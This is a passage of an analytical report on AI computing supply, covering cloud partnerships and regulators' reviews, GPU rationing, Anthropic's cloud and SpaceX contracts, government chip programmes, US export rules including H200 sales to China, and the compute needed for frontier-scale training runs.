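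Large contracts probably did more to hurt small customers than any intent to harm them. One cloud company complained internally that a few big customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and that this was "driving hoarding behavior".

### What the regulators concluded

The FTC staff did not conclude that the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law. They identified access to computing, switching costs and the flow of confidential information as areas to watch, and said that a proper judgement would need evidence from companies outside the study. They also did not know whether the cloud provider that had been turning away start-ups in 2023 was still doing so.

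Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, and Ferguson became the FTC's chairman within days. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's review of the report, still described the report's significance as uncertain that August. The report's lasting value is its record of contract terms that outsiders could otherwise only guess at.

European and British regulators examined the partnerships under merger law, which applies only when one company gains enough power over another. In June 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so the Commission could not review the partnership as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can intervene at a lower level of power, which it calls material influence, but it also closed its cases without a full investigation. It decided in September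 2024 that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify for review, and in November that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

The Microsoft case was closer. In March 2025 the British authority decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. The authority based this partly on OpenAI's falling dependence on Microsoft for computing. These decisions settled whether merger rules applied, not whether the partnerships were good or bad for other developers.

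### How clouds ration themselves

Hyperscalers rent out some of the chips they buy and use others to train their own models and run products such as search and advertising. Google has said that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. That half includes running Google's own Gemini models for business customers.

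A manager with 1,000 free chips has to choose between an outside customer who pays rent and a colleague who may pay nothing. The colleague might use the chips to support a subscription product, improve a model or keep a large customer from leaving. Any of these could be worth more than the rent, but their value is harder to estimate. At hyperscalers, executives settle such conflicts.

In 2023 Microsoft rationed GPUs among its internal teams, and OpenAI had to slow its development, according to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, a newsletter summary of The Information's reporting. Some cloud providers had ordered chips too late. Google said it was meeting nearly all its customers' demand, helped by its TPUs, although its H100s for large customers had run out by August. Naveen Rao, who then ran the start-up MosaicML, said outside customers with multi-year commitments did best. An engineer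 at the venture firm Root Ventures found it impossible to get servers without prepaying or knowing someone.

Microsoft's own teams did better in the next shortage. On 24 April 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to internal teams and bigger customers, and that smaller firms were competing for the remaining servers at higher prices. The affected start-ups were well funded, with investors including Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind Oxygen. Hemant Taneja, who runs General Catalyst, surveyed founders on whether they could get computing power.

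That account comes from founders, investors and one unnamed person who knew about the survey, and its opening doesn't say how many chips were moved or customers refused. *Market Chatter* (2026), MT Newswires' same-day report of the story, said the clouds had "stockpiled" GPUs, which suggests idle chips, but The Information had described chips going to other users. Microsoft did not immediately reply to the newswire. The broad claim is still credible because clouds had little left to rent that spring.

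Small customers who wait for spare capacity also depend on how clouds plan. On calls with investors in the summer of 2026, the hyperscalers said that they commit to land and power years ahead but buy chips only months before a building opens. *Nvidia and the Hyperscalers High Stakes Poker Game* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that if demand changes, "you just slow down" the largest component, the chips. A laboratory that has signed a minimum commitment gives a cloud a firmer reason to order chips than a start-up that might want 64 GPUs next spring.

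### From one cloud to many

Exclusive partnerships began to loosen once the laboratories needed more than their partners could deliver. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. In January 2025 it gave up exclusivity and kept only the right to match other clouds' offers for OpenAI's new capacity. That October it gave up this right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By February 2026 OpenAI had signed with Google and Amazon as well as Oracle and CoreWeave.

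Anthropic had never relied on a single cloud provider, and it added suppliers fast. It agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, then signed with Microsoft that November and with CoreWeave in April 2026. Because it uses Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, it can send each job to whichever is cheapest and move work elsewhere when one supplier raises its price. UncoverAlpha thinks Nvidia does not want customers to be able to do this. But Anthropic's engineers must keep its software working on several kinds of chip.

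Anthropic's amended IPO filing of 2 November 2026 lists the minimum it has promised to spend with each of the three big cloud providers. Sean (2026) calculated the yearly averages in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Cloud | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
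| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

These are minimums, so if Anthropic had used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by the end of the contract, it would still owe the other $20 billion. Exclusivity has ended, but Anthropic now has about $34 billion a year that it cannot spend elsewhere. It has some protection, since Microsoft must deliver its capacity in blocks and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. This may matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

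The $110 billion owed to Amazon is almost 14 times the $8 billion that Amazon had invested by January 2025, so most of the money no longer fits the early pattern of an investment returning to the investor as cloud spending. Revenue from customers now covers Anthropic's computing costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion of revenue and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion from investors in its history and still held $131 billion. Much of that was raised recently, and cash from different sources can't be told apart once it is in the bank, but a company that still holds 93 per cent of what it raised has not been relying on its cloud partners' cash to pay its bills.

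Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose funding from Google just when it is struggling to pay its Google cloud bill. Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, is lending money towards Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes. The 9 per cent interest on the notes accumulates instead of being due in cash.

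Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic is committed to paying its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time. In the year from October 2026 it must pay $69.8 billion on all its commitments, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its cash would cover almost two years of such payments. A younger laboratory with the same contracts but no such reserve could not survive a bad year, and a sensible cloud provider would not have offered it those contracts.

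### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic rents computing capacity from a direct competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own training. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, which Epoch AI estimates at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, along with part of the newer Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. That is $15 billion a year at the full rate, and nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, 2026).

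Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so only a small part of the $45 billion is guaranteed. Three months at the full fee come to $3.75 billion, a twelfth of the total. Other clouds were asking for five-year commitments that spring, so Anthropic had obtained an enormous cluster on terms closer to what a start-up would want.

Anthropic seems to be paying above the market rate, and Epoch AI also thinks the premium may be large. If the $15 billion annual fee covered only Colossus 1, it would work out at $5.71 per H100 equivalent per hour, compared with $2.10 to $2.70 for one-year H100 rentals in April. The true rate is lower because the fee also covers a share of Colossus 2, but even if that share were as large as Colossus 1, the rate would be about $2.85. No other provider was offering that much working capacity at once, and other clouds were booked up for months.

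The short notice period is a risk to both companies. SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok, and during the spring shortage Anthropic would have had little hope of replacing them within three months. But SpaceX has come to need the rent. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $2.56 billion in the second. Three months of Anthropic's full fee would be about half of the third-quarter total. Anthropic has already cut back what it rents by declining to renew its lease on SpaceX's H200s.

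Google rents GPUs from SpaceX too, although Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Google signed a deal in June 2026 for about 110,000 GPUs and has owed $920 million a month since October, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors. That is about $11.50 per GPU per hour. When the largest owner of AI chips pays a competitor that much, its own cloud probably has few to spare for start-ups.

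The new arrangements have reduced the leading laboratories' dependence on any one investor, which was the FTC staff's main worry, but have probably made it harder for smaller customers to get computing capacity. While OpenAI was tied to Microsoft, its demand fell mostly on one cloud, and a start-up that Microsoft turned away could try Google or Amazon. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held large contracts with all three, as well as with CoreWeave. Epoch AI considers the two laboratories the most likely cause of that year's tight supply and rising rents. A small customer now finds the same two laboratories ahead of it at nearly every large cloud.

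## Purchases by governments, and laws on who is served first

A country whose researchers and start-ups are waiting behind OpenAI and Anthropic for chips can buy some with public money, as several governments have done since 2023. A government can also make rules about whom a chipmaker serves first, but only if the chipmaker has to obey them. For Nvidia and AMD, that government is mainly the United States, whose export law also determines whether many other governments can complete their purchases.

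A sovereign buyer is a government, or a company it owns or directs, that buys AI chips for national purposes. Many well-known cases fit only part of this definition. Some state-backed companies rent most of their chips to foreigners, and some governments pay for chip time without owning any chips.

### Humain and its American tenant

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. Aramco, the state oil company, has since bought 49% of it, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The state controls Humain, but much of what Humain buys is for foreign companies. In October 2026 it announced plans for up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity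 With NVIDIA* (2026). The neocloud Nebius is the first customer for a much larger campus at Neom, on the Red Sea (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

Renting chips to foreign customers can serve a national purpose, as exporting oil does, because it earns money and gives the country a place in the industry. But Saudi researchers don't get to use the rented chips. Humain is therefore a sovereign buyer only for the chips it keeps for its own cloud and models, and it rents out the rest.

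Humain's orders have also been far smaller than its announcements. Nvidia said in May 2025 that Humain would start with 18,000 GB300s, and that November Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The October 2026 expansion covers about 27,000 chips. Roughly 6,000 are B300s, which Humain planned to start installing before the end of the year. The other 21,000 are from the Vera Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, and would arrive in 2027 if the parties reach final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 27,000 count towards its earlier targets.

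Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that some of Humain's AMD MI355X chips were already serving customers, but did not give the number of chips. Humain, AMD and Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027.

A shortage of power may be holding Humain back more than a shortage of chips. In November a state fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million in two loans. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) points out that the smaller loan buys GPUs for about 25 megawatts, while the larger pays for substations and power lines that could serve 1,000 megawatts, 40 times as much.

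### G42 and Stargate UAE

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify by ownership because the Emirati state does not own it outright. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the country's "national AI champion". The state directs G42 enough to make it a sovereign buyer, although it raises private money and sells to private customers.

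G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, within a planned five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. At 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts, the first 200 megawatts could hold about 96,000 chips and the full gigawatt 480,000. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in October 2026 G42 still expected the first phase to start operating that year. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the first two buildings were complete. Operators still have to install and test servers in a finished building, so Stargate UAE was at most starting up at the end of the year.

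The rest of the campus may not be built as originally planned. In March, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, where Amazon's services were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces have since named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that planners now want several smaller sites across the country, some underground and ringed with air defences. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new design. Spreading the chips out would protect them but make it harder to link them all for one training run.

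### Public computers and subsidised time

India's government mostly subsidises the rental of chips instead of buying them. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, private companies offer GPUs and the state pays up to 40 per cent of the rent for users it approves. By the end of 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 chips, and in February 2026 the government promised 20,000 more. Those figures count what suppliers have agreed to provide, so fewer chips may be running. Users pay around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. At that price demand exceeds supply, so officials have to choose who gets chips. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, received 4,096 H100s for six months and later released a model with 105 billion parameters. India's programme meets the definition's test of national purpose better than Humain does.

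Britain is the clearest example of a government buying chips. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for them (Smith, 2023, *How is the global run on AI hardware affecting startups?*), enough for roughly 3,000 H100s at that year's server prices. Isambard-AI, the largest of the resulting machines, opened fully in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each combining an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. Academics, public bodies and some companies apply for time on it, and users do not pay market rent. Voltage Park, the non-profit cloud, had more than four times as many chips in 2023.

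The European Union has the most ambitious public plan but has made the least progress. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, which companies and governments would pay for together. By April it was planning up to five. The formal call for bids slipped into 2026, so none of the sites could realistically have been running by the end of that year. Europe's existing public supercomputers are smaller, but start-ups have used them to avoid the queue for Nvidia chips. Smith described how Silo AI, a Finnish company preparing to train a language model, turned to LUMI, a public machine in Finland built with AMD chips. Peter Sarlin, Silo AI's chief executive, said the company had to put a lot of work into software that Nvidia users get ready-made.

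The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) allocates computing to researchers but has bought very little of it. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers time on federal supercomputers and computing donated by companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million, mostly in chip time. If the whole pledge had been chip time, it would have covered about 1,100 H100s for a year at 2024 contract rental prices.

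| Programme | Planned or ordered | Running in late 2026 | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain | About 27,000 Nvidia GPUs in the latest plan, up to 600,000 in an earlier one | AMD chips, number not public | Paying customers, including foreign ones |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, or up to 480,000 GB300s | Two buildings finished for the first 200 megawatts | OpenAI, G42 and their customers |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 58,000 GPUs | Up to about 38,000 offered by the end of 2025 | Approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies |
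| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s | All installed | Researchers and companies that win time |
| EU gigafactories | Up to five sites of about 100,000 chips | None expected | Not yet settled |
| NAIRR pilot | Donated time and existing federal machines | Varies with donations | American researchers and educators |

### New developers or new addresses

There is no public evidence that a frontier model has been trained on any of these machines. OpenAI is the developer most likely to do so, because it will have a large share of Stargate UAE. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* found that OpenAI already rents the vast majority of the computing it uses, so Abu Dhabi would be one more supplier.

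Under the preliminary terms of a 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 chips a year, with one-fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia, xAI agreed in November 2025 to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. Gulf states also invest directly in existing developers. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that regional funds were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

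Public money creates some new developers. Sarvam might not have trained as large a model without the Indian subsidy, but its 4,096 H100s had only about one-seventieth of the computing power of Colossus 1, the Memphis site that Anthropic rents. Before Stargate, the Emirates had a state-funded developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained its largest Falcon model in 2023 on chips rented from Amazon. A state can therefore support its own developer by renting chips abroad, and if it builds a huge data centre at home, foreign developers may fill it.

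Placing chips in new locations can still add to the world's usable supply. Where American data centres lack power, chips in the Gulf may run instead of sitting in storage, which is the best economic argument for sending them there. New locations also matter to countries that have almost no chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found only 30 countries with GPUs in a public cloud region. China and the United States had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. A few thousand public chips can let a country's researchers adapt models to local languages, even if that is too few to train a frontier model.

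### Why Washington has to agree

A government with the money and a powered building for advanced AI chips may still need an American licence to buy them. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and the United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, depends on American equipment. Shipping a chip from Taiwan to Riyadh without a licence can therefore break American law even if the chip never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences.

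Saudi Arabia and the Emirates came under this requirement in 2023 partly by accident. BIS extended its chip controls to countries on several existing lists, and both were on one for missile technology. Each large order then needed individual approval, and the American government could ask for something in return.

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. That November the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Each company's chips would use about 73 megawatts, a little over a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

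BIS then removed most of the remaining obstacles for the Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule of 10 July, lets Emirati government agencies, but not government-owned companies, receive AI chips without a licence. Two Emirati AI companies also qualify, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. These are evidently G42 and its cloud business Core42, since *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists both as beneficiaries, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other American companies. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, corrects press reports that described the whole country as exempt.

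BIS justified the change partly by the Emirates' help in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and by more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Neither reason concerns the risk that chips might reach China, which BIS addressed separately by pointing to the Emirates' own trade controls and to an American enforcement officer stationed there. But according to Freifeld, the Emirates is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the international export-control groups.

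Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump. BIS also promised to look favourably on licences for MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, reported that MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. These connections do not prove that anyone traded licences for private gain, but they make it hard to judge the decision on its stated reasons, and outsiders have little else to judge when licences are decided case by case.

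A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the exemption would end arguments inside the administration over each G42 licence. The exemption also leaves Washington with less to bargain with. Its main remaining leverage is the April 2027 deadline, which gives G42 a strong reason to come under American ownership or control.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had tried to replace country-by-country bargaining with fixed limits. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies could receive chips without a licence. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would normally get none. Buyers in all other countries needed a licence for large orders, which BIS would normally approve until the country's total reached a set limit and refuse after that, as the trade-law firm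 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained.

BIS set the allocations in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The standard allocation for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone, with 96,000 chips each more than twice as fast as an H100, would have been around four times the limit.

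A country could exceed its allocation in two main ways. Its government could sign a security agreement with Washington to double it, or a data-centre company could apply for approval as a trusted operator, with a separate and larger limit. Approved American and allied companies could build in most countries under a single authorisation if they kept most of their computing at home or in allied countries. The rule would have restricted owning chips more tightly than using them, since a Polish start-up could still rent plenty in Warsaw, though most likely from Microsoft or Google.

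Supporters wanted the largest clusters to stay in countries where smuggling and theft were least likely. Gomes notes that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Limits known in advance would also have made it harder to trade chips for favours.

Nvidia warned that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones. This argument was weak in the short run, since Chinese manufacturers could not meet demand at home. Critics had a stronger argument that the limits were blunt. Poland and Switzerland were in the middle tier alongside countries with far weaker controls, and a country's total is a poor guide to whether a particular buyer will resell its chips.

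The limits never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS enforced the worldwide licence requirement only for countries on its older lists and for companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies were. On 31 May 2026 it had to publish a reminder that the requirement still applied to companies with Chinese parents, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

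BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same document introduced new controls on remote access, which also require licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Concern about chips leaking through third countries, which the repealed rule was designed to address, remained.

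### Americans first

In 2025 the Republican senator Jim Banks, with support from Democrats including Warren, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over buyers in China and other embargoed countries. To get a licence to sell advanced chips to those countries, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders.

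Suppose a Chinese company offers Nvidia a high price for 10,000 chips. Under the act, Nvidia would have to offer them to American buyers first, and could not export them while any American order was still waiting. This would amount to a ban during a long shortage and have almost no effect when chips were plentiful.

Supporters of the bill thought it unfair that American start-ups and universities had to wait while a geopolitical rival was served. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to supply others and that the bill would restrict competition. A few months later, Nvidia's own researchers and many cloud companies were short of chips, so the claim that no one needed protection now looks weak.

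But the bill would probably have done little for the customers its supporters mentioned. It ranked buyers by nationality but did not rank American buyers against each other. Amazon and Microsoft, which backed it, were the largest American buyers and would have been well placed to take any chips that China lost. A start-up that wants 64 GPUs for six hours rents them from a cloud provider instead of ordering from Nvidia, so it would have benefited only if the provider passed its priority on.

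The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the act, and negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

### H200s for China

President Trump announced the same month that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, set out the terms, whose central idea comes from the GAIN AI Act. BIS had normally refused such sales, but it would now judge each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200's TPP is about the same as the H100's, and AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit. Blackwell chips are well above it.

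The seller has to certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times", and will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Read strictly, these conditions should have stopped most sales in 2026. Nvidia forecast in August that supply would hold back its growth for another year, and H200s come from the same family of TSMC production lines as Blackwell. The phrase about lead times makes the certificate much easier to sign, because an American customer who waits a year has not been delayed if a year's wait has become normal.

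Separately, for each type of chip, the total computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States since the chip went on sale there. If US users have received a million H200s, China can receive 500,000. Because the count is cumulative, past US shipments can allow exports to China long after US buyers have moved to newer chips.

Independent American laboratories must test samples from every shipment in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China. This route also lets the government collect a share of the revenue, which the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* put at up to 25 per cent. Buyers must also show that they screen their own customers. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre outside China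 still faces a presumption of refusal.

The administration argued that the H200 is generations behind the best American chips, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Supporters of looser controls also argue that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Opponents think the sales supply what Chinese chipmakers cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* sets out both arguments and notes that Beijing is pursuing self-reliance anyway, which makes lasting dependence less likely. At a hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that the chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and its armed forces, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by its Republican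 chairman, Brian Mast, that would tighten control of such sales and require the administration to notify Congress of them (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

A chip described as "generations behind" can also be useful. American customers were still renewing contracts on the even older H100 in the spring of 2026.

The US has approved far more chips for sale to China than have been delivered. From December 2025 to May 2026, chipmakers applied to send more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) also reported that, in the Pentagon's view, some of the buyers had links to the Chinese military. If all the approved chips were H200s, the cap would require at least 1.76 million American shipments. But the total includes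 both Nvidia and AMD chips, and each type has its own limit.

The records mark these licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Earlier in the year, Chinese officials had also discouraged companies from buying them. The sales therefore can't have taken many chips from American customers during the worst of the 2026 shortage. If the approved chips ship, they will equal roughly three sites the size of Colossus 1.

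## How many developers can reach frontier scale

Whether another 880,000 chips would let Chinese companies keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic depends on what the companies need the chips for. A developer can train one very large model on a fraction of that number, but to stay near the frontier it also needs chips for experiments, failed runs, and serving the customers whose payments fund the next model. Frontier scale can therefore mean enough computing power for one final training run or for the whole programme around it. At the end of 2026, about a dozen developers could probably manage a single run of the size that American state laws treat as frontier. Only about five have had enough computing power for a whole programme built around a model as large as the year's biggest.

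### One training run

A short formula gives the size of a run:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second. At 35 per cent of that, a slightly cautious assumption for a real training run, each chip does 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

A convenient threshold for frontier scale is 10^26 operations. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers cover models whose training took more than that, and California includes later fine-tuning in the total. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has now mostly repealed, used the same threshold for its requirements on "controlled models", according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". GPT-4's training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations,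 which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda in 2023 | 2,512 | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 20 months | 17 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 20,000 | 5.5 months | 4.5 years |
| 20,000 GB300s, a single order available in December 2026 | about 50,000 | 66 days | 22 months |
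| Colossus 1 | about 300,000 | 11 days | 110 days |

These times apply only if every chip works on the same job throughout. The times in the GB300 row also depend on counting each chip as about 2.5 H100s, which is roughly the ratio Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses for the related GB200.

Epoch AI thinks training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, which would rule out a run of 3.6 years. To reach 10^26 operations in nine months, a developer needs at least 12,000 H100s. The original Andromeda cluster and Isambard-AI, Britain's public machine, are too small, and so is the cluster used by Sarvam, the Indian start-up with the government grant. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could have done at most 2.3 × 10^25 operations in six months, which passes the European threshold of 10^25 but is less than a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26.

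A training run of 10^26 operations uses about 79 million H100-hours. At $2.35 an hour, the one-year rent in March 2026, that costs roughly $190 million. Many start-ups could raise this much, but they could not rent chips for only the length of one run. Renting 20,000 GB300s for 66 days at $4 an hour would cost $127 million. A one-year lease on the same machines would cost $700 million, and the five-year contract that clouds preferred for most of 2026 would cost $3.5 billion. The length of the contract therefore probably kept out more developers than the cost of the computing.

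### The largest runs

The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the American threshold. Epoch AI based this estimate largely on statements by xAI, which it describes as "often vague".

No developer has published how much computation it used to train its largest model of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic used around 10^27 operations for Mythos, based on the company's overall chip supply. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted that this roughly matches the long-term trend, which Epoch AI estimates at about a fivefold increase every year since 2020, with a range of four to six. If the largest run had grown exactly fivefold in the year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. The largest runs of the year were therefore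 probably at least ten times the American mark, and possibly 25 times.

At ten times the mark, a developer needs 200,000 H100 equivalents for five and a half months. OpenAI can find that many in one place, and it has said that it trained GPT-5.5 at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site held 1.11 million H100 equivalents in August 2026 and puts its cost by then at $35.8 billion.

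Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The largest developers should reach the nine-month limit on run length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, they will have to add chips faster or link several sites to keep compute growing at the same pace.

### The computing around a run

Developers seldom say how they divide their chips, but three have revealed enough for an estimate. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at OpenAI in 2024. The same was true of MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they prepared to go public. The rest went to trial runs, generating artificial training data and basic research.

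Experiments let a developer check whether its method will work before it commits months of chip time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas making this point on a podcast, and gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI trained on more data than anyone had used before. Reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspected that xAI lacked the improvements in method that its competitors had found through experiments.

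Developers also need chips to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using more of it for research in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

These proportions allow a rough estimate of a developer's total computing needs. Suppose a developer completes one run of 10^27 operations a year, which would occupy 91,000 H100s for the whole year. If final runs are a third of its research computing, an assumption for illustration, research takes 272,000 H100s. If inference takes as much as research, the developer needs about 540,000, six times what the final run required. Renting them at $2.35 an hour would cost $11 billion a year, compared with $1.9 billion for the final run alone.

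The total depends heavily on the assumption that final runs use a third of research computing. If they used only a fifth, it would be about 900,000. Still, the $11 billion is close to what leading laboratories have spent. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and OpenAI paid $16.3 billion.

### Who owns the chips

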